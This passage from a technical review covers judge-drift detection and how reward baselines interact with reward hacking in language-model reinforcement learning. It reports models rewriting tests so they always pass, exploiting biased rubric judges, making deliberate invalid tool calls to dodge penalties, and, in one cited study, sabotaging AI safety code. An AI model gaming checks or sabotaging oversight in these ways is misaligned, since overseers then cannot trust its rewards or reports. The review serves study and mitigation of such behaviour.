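Li's study gives the most detailed error rates for distinguishing a change in the judge from a change in the system being judged, though it covers monitoring finished products, not training. A language model judges a stream of outputs, and after every few outputs it also rescores an item from a fixed set with human labels. Because these items stay the same, only a change in the judge can move their scores.

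The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each rescored item by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged. In that case, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so checking after every item doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. The test uses a higher threshold when there are several scoring criteria.

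Li tried this on one dataset of assistant responses and one of summaries. Replacing the judge with a newer model raised most scores slightly, by up to 0.07.

| | False alarms, responses | False alarms, summaries | New judge detected, responses | New judge detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| Betting test | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

A common alternative is to run a rolling z-test at the 5% level after every new score. This gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams where nothing had changed, because each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the test runs hundreds of times.

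Li's method needed enough fixed items to identify the cause of a change in scores. With 200 items and one rescored for every five outputs, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to a stricter scoring prompt. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The second test also used a simulated change and a shorter wait before identifying a cause. A training run could avoid much of this delay by rescoring all 200 items at once, which takes about as much grading as three batches of 64.

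CUSUM has had mixed results in other work on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on one model's dialogues, then applied it to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), CUSUM detected the onset about 3.4 tokens earlier than a simple threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

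Drift detection is rarely used in the reinforcement learning of language models. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a measured false-alarm rate for CUSUM, ADWIN or a GLR test on the rewards of such a run. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift on a frozen set of responses, but leaves validating the method to future work.

Most published warning signs are informal. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) finds that training often collapses soon after the generation and training software begin to compute different token probabilities. In the failed LEGO-RL run, a measure of agreement between the two fell below 0.95 eight steps before the run ended, but four steps after learning had stopped. The 0.95 threshold came from the same run, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

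The closest results on training runs are about when reward hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and asked language-model agents to use the training logs to find when hacking began. The best agent was off by 20 steps on average over six runs. *SimHack* (2026) has step-by-step records of rewards and detected hacking for 325 coding runs, but it uses them to predict, before training begins, when hacking will start.

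## Can a stale baseline hide or strengthen reward hacking?

A stale baseline does little to hide reward hacking, but it could strengthen or weaken it depending on the stage of training. In on-policy training, the average update on an exploit does not depend on the baseline, so any effect has to come from finite steps, reused data or discarded responses. No published experiment seems to have varied a baseline's memory and measured the effect on hacking.

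### How hacking takes hold

Reward hacking usually starts with a response that the model rarely gives. For example, a coding model might overwrite the test function once in a thousand attempts. On a problem it can't solve, only that response earns a reward, so the update makes it more likely. Later batches contain more such responses, and because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, it starts overwriting tests on other problems too. Average reward rises, but true quality stays the same or gets worse.

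Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this divergence with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a policy against the smaller ones. The policy's score from the small model (the proxy reward) kept rising. Its score from the large model (the true reward) rose and then fell, roughly as

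true reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). One value of α fitted small reward models of every size, so size affected only β, and with it how far training could go before true reward turned down.

More recent studies show how quickly this can happen in language models. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which the model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it. Training uses only a proxy reward, whether the tests pass, and never the true reward, whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then went from almost never hacking to hacking in 80–90% of responses during training,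 and in over 96% in the final evaluation. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they could find before.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gave two small models write access to the test function on coding problems. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the rewritten versions. They then went back to honest attempts until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with ones that only printed a message and always passed. This happened with all five random seeds for both models. Hacking returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Learning from correct solutions therefore delays hacking, and a model that rarely solves its problems is more at risk.

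In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking methods, then trained it on some of the coding environments used for Anthropic's production models. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

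Rubric judges are also vulnerable to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues gave judges known biases by adding 0.5 to the score of any response with a particular feature, such as self-praise. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the medical setting, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Hacking began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary learning reinforced the feature along with answer quality.

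Models do not always learn to hack when a loophole exists. Without the contaminated fine-tuning data, only two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

The starting rate of hacking also doesn't reliably predict when most responses will be hacks. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Some models with higher hacking rates before training reached onset later. Sampling more responses per prompt made onset earlier. GRPO's normalization may be one reason, since the advantage of the only successful response in a group of G is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

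### What a baseline can hide

As a baseline follows rewards upward, an exploit that once produced unusually large advantages comes to produce ordinary ones. This hides hacking in the advantages, but a perfectly fresh baseline would have the same effect.

A stale baseline temporarily makes a jump in reward from exploits more visible on a chart of average advantage, unless the run centres its advantages. GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group, so their average stays at zero even when exploits raise the average reward from 0.3 to 1. With a stale baseline of 0.3, the average advantage would be +0.7 just after that jump.

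Raw reward shows the rise under any baseline, but not its cause. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a checker accepts the same responses in two worlds, one where they are all correct and one where some are hacks. The rewards are then identical, so training proceeds identically, and every quantity computed from the prompts, responses and rewards has the same distribution in both worlds. An alarm based on those quantities would go off equally often in both. Past rewards are the same in both worlds too, so no choice of baseline can help tell them apart.

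The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer and that nobody uses outside knowledge of which answers are right. A person reading the responses or a language model inspecting the logs does use such knowledge, which is how the agents in Wang and colleagues' study could find where hacking began.

Moya and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they properly checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct.

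Filters can hide saturation more effectively than baselines do. Suppose the model exploits half of its prompts every time, earning a reward of 1, and averages 0.5 on the rest, where each group has mixed rewards. The true average reward is 0.75. If the run discards groups whose rewards are all the same, as DAPO does, and plots only the rewards it trains on, the chart shows 0.5 and leaves out the fully exploited prompts.

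### A slow baseline as a record

A slow baseline can help expose hacking because, unlike a group baseline, it keeps a summary of the model's earlier rewards. If exploits raise a prompt's reward from 0.3 to 1, SPO's baseline at its slowest takes about 17 visits to the prompt to close half the gap. An engineer could compare current rewards with the stored baselines and start by reading responses to the prompts with the largest sudden gains.

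The gap between reward and a stale baseline is a limited sign of reward hacking because it shrinks as the baseline catches up, and genuine improvements also produce it. Comparing reward with a frozen copy of the early averages would detect hacking better, for the same reason that a CUSUM test works better with a fixed reference.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) ran a related experiment on classic reinforcement learning tasks, such as controlling simulated robots and moving boxes in a grid. It trained agents on a reward model's predictions instead of the observed reward. The reward model learned from data collected before the main training and was then frozen. If it had kept learning, it would have learned to predict the bonus for hacking. In five of seven tasks, agents trained this way matched the study's oracle agent on the true objective.

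In the Absent Supervisor task, the early data didn't capture the true reward, and the agent still learned to hack. The method is also only loosely comparable to a baseline, because it replaced the reward itself, while subtracting an old average from a hacked reward doesn't change which response scores higher.

### One prompt in three phases

The strengthening claim is easier to assess on a single prompt. Suppose the model samples 16 responses to a coding problem it has never solved, so the prompt's historical baseline starts at 0. One response exploits the grader. The exploit spreads until all 16 responses use it, but the baseline has risen only to 0.3 by then. Much later, when the baseline has reached 0.95, engineers repair the grader, and exploits earn 0 from then on.

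| | Group baseline | Group baseline, divided by the standard deviation | Historical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: the one exploit | +0.94 | +3.87 | +1.00 |
| Discovery: each of 15 failures | −0.06 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Saturation: each of 16 exploits | 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| After repair, no honest success: each of 16 exploits | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| After repair, one honest success: that success | +0.94 | +3.87 | +0.05 |
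| After repair, one honest success: each of 15 exploits | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.95 |

At discovery, the two baselines give the exploit nearly the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a much bigger difference. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula for a group of n responses in which K earn the higher reward. Each of those has an advantage of √((n − K)/K), which is 3.87 for one success in 16, 1 for eight and 0 for all 16. (Some code uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 3.75 for a lone success.)

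As the exploit spreads, it also reduces the advantage of honest successes. If four of 16 responses are honest successes and the rest fail, each success has an unscaled group advantage of +0.75. If eight of the failures become exploits, the group mean rises to 0.75 and each honest success gets only +0.25. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) identifies this distortion as a structural weakness of group baselines. A historical baseline avoids it until the exploits enter the history. But neither baseline can favor an honest success over an exploit, because the two responses earn the same reward.

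Once the exploit saturates, training with a group baseline stops reinforcing it, while training with a historical baseline keeps reinforcing it until the baseline catches up with the reward. At SPO's settled update rates, the advantage takes between 20 and 65 visits to a prompt to fall from 0.7 to below 0.05, which could mean 170 to 550 steps in Xu and Ding's maths run. Batch centring would remove little of this extra reinforcement if exploits took over only a few prompts.

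When a model already solves a prompt, a low baseline has the same effect as adding failures to a group of successes. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens when such failures are added. Adding one artificial zero reward to 16 successes gives each success a normalized advantage of +0.24, and adding 16 gives each +0.98. According to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

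If all 16 responses still use the exploit after the repair, they all earn 0, and the group baseline gives no signal. The historical baseline gives each one an advantage of −0.95, which discourages the exploit. But it would also give −0.95 to an honest attempt that fails, and it barely reinforces the first honest success, as in Shen and colleagues' example of a forgotten coding problem.

An experiment on catching hacks suggests that this negative push could matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained models with a check that they could exploit and a limited number of more thorough checks. Suppose a group has four exploits and twelve honest failures, and the thorough check catches all four exploits. If caught exploits earn the same reward as failures, all 16 rewards are equal, so every group advantage is zero. Under that rule, on coding problems, checking the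 groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups. When caught exploits instead earned less than failures, checking the same low-pass groups removed hacking with about half as many thorough checks as random selection used.

This supports the idea that removing an exploit's reward may not be enough and that training may need to penalize the exploit. It doesn't show that a high historical baseline would work as well, because such a baseline penalizes exploits and honest failures equally.

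### The same average update

If the advantages are unscaled and the group mean excludes the response being scored, both baselines give the same average on-policy update in every phase, because baseline error cancels out of that average, as shown earlier. This holds despite the large differences the table seems to show in how training treats exploits.

With finite steps, a stale baseline can still change individual runs. Suppose the model gives the exploit 95% of the time and an honest solution 5% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. Each response has its own score, as in the earlier two-response example, and the step size is 1. A fresh baseline is 1, so every advantage is zero and the probabilities never change. With the baseline fixed at 0.3, sampling the exploit raises its probability to 95.3%, while sampling the honest solution lowers the exploit's probability to 83.4%. Weighted by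 how often each response is sampled, the average change in the scores is zero.

In about two thirds of runs, the first ten samples are all exploits, which raises the exploit's probability to 97%. The other runs include at least one large move back toward the honest solution. This is the committal behavior described earlier rather than a steady push toward hacking.

An exploit that works on only some prompts can make the difference look larger. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that training discourages a wrong answer, through the baseline, on prompts where it is rejected and reinforces it on prompts where it is accepted. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer equally often on every prompt, 40% of the prompts accept it, and the overall success rate is 0.6 on each prompt. The wrong answer earns 0.4 on average, so its average advantage is −0.2 with a fresh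 baseline and +0.1 with a historical baseline of 0.3. Training would then reinforce more of the sampled exploits than it should. However, the other responses get the same extra 0.3, so the difference again cancels on average.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested how such pushes add up in a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication. They computed its updates exactly, with no sampling noise or baseline error. When only one of 64 prompts accepted a given wrong answer, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 0.13 to 0.025. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 0.16, which was not clearly different from the start. But when the learning rate was three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. Step size can therefore determine whether hacking grows or shrinks, even when the baseline is exactly right.

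Noise in the updates can also affect the final model, even when the average update stays the same. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, one method checked a random subset of responses and enlarged the corrections so that the average update matched the one from checking every passing response. Both methods reduced hacking in the Countdown-Code task. In three seeds, the full check ended within about two points of the best method's accuracy on new problems, while the random check ended 8.0 to 11.5 points below it.

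This result is the best available reason to think that baseline error could matter for hacking, since baseline error in on-policy training also adds noise without changing the average. But the noise in this experiment came from large, rare corrections to single groups, while a stale baseline adds a smoother error. In addition, the harm observed was lower accuracy, and hacking fell under both procedures.

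### Reused and discarded responses

With reused data, the average update does depend on the baseline. A low baseline pulls the policy toward the policy that generated the responses, and a high baseline pushes it away. Whether this strengthens reward hacking depends on which way the policy is moving.

Suppose the batch comes from a policy that used the exploit 95% of the time, and training on other prompts has since lowered that to 90%. Both answers still earn 1. Without importance weights, a stale baseline of 0.3 raises the exploit's score relative to the honest solution's by 0.07 on average, which slows the model's move away from the exploit. A fresh baseline of 1 wouldn't change the relative score. If the policy has instead moved from 95% to 97%, the same stale baseline lowers the exploit's relative score by 0.03 on average and slows its spread.

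A low baseline therefore slows change in both directions when training reuses data. It could slow hacking while the exploit is spreading and then make it harder to unlearn. After a repair, the baseline from past rewards is too high, so the policy abandons the exploit faster. PPO's clipping wouldn't prevent the pull at saturation, because a response with a probability of 95% can become at most 1.05 times as likely, well under the usual limit of 1.2.

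Discarding responses causes a different problem, even in on-policy training. Discarding a response has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, which makes its advantage zero. The company Cursor found this problem in its coding model Composer, which learns from real users' requests. Training originally discarded responses with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that this let the model avoid negative rewards, and that Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

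A stale historical baseline would make this exploit more or less attractive. Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of honest attempts at a hard task. If the baseline is also 0.2, a discarded response is worth the same as an average honest attempt. If rewards have recently fallen and the baseline is still 0.5, a discarded response is effectively worth 0.5, and the average update favors broken calls. A baseline of 0.05 would discourage them. The same arithmetic applies to any run that discards responses and scores the rest against a stored average, although Cursor's account doesn't include a test of this.

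### How strong is the evidence?

The closest experiments on reward hacking did not vary the baseline's memory. SimHack varied model size, prompt order, responses per prompt and learning rate. Li, Pandey and Chen varied the learning rate and how widely an exploit worked, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* varied the rewards for caught exploits. The experiments with historical baselines, such as Kim and colleagues' test of different discounts, measured accuracy but not hacking.

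The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that using a separate baseline for each prompt, as RLOO does, can make a model vulnerable to reward hacking, and describes a method that uses the mean of the whole batch instead. This claim is about which prompts share a baseline, not how old the rewards are. It is also doubtful once a prompt is fully exploited. If every response to that prompt earns a reward of 1 and the batch average is 0.5, the batch baseline gives each exploit an advantage of +0.5 for as long as the other prompts stay hard, while RLOO gives each one zero.

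| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Centred advantages hide the level of reward, whether the baseline is fresh or stale | Derived | They average zero by construction |
| Training rewards alone cannot show whether a rise comes from hacking | Derived | Moya and colleagues' proof, with no outside knowledge of correctness |
| After exploits saturate a prompt, a low history keeps reinforcing the sampled ones | Derived | The three-phase example, before any centring |
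| With reused data, a low history slows both the spread of an exploit and its removal | Derived | A two-response example without importance weights |
| A high history makes discarded responses more attractive | Derived | A discarded response has zero advantage |
| Noise from a stale baseline changes how much a model hacks | Indirectly supported | Experiments on step size and on noisy corrections |
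| A high history speeds recovery after a grader repair | Indirectly supported | Experiments with penalties for caught exploits |
| Runs with longer baseline memory end up hacking more | Untested | No experiment found |
| Comparing rewards with a slow baseline catches hacking early enough to help | Untested | No experiment found |
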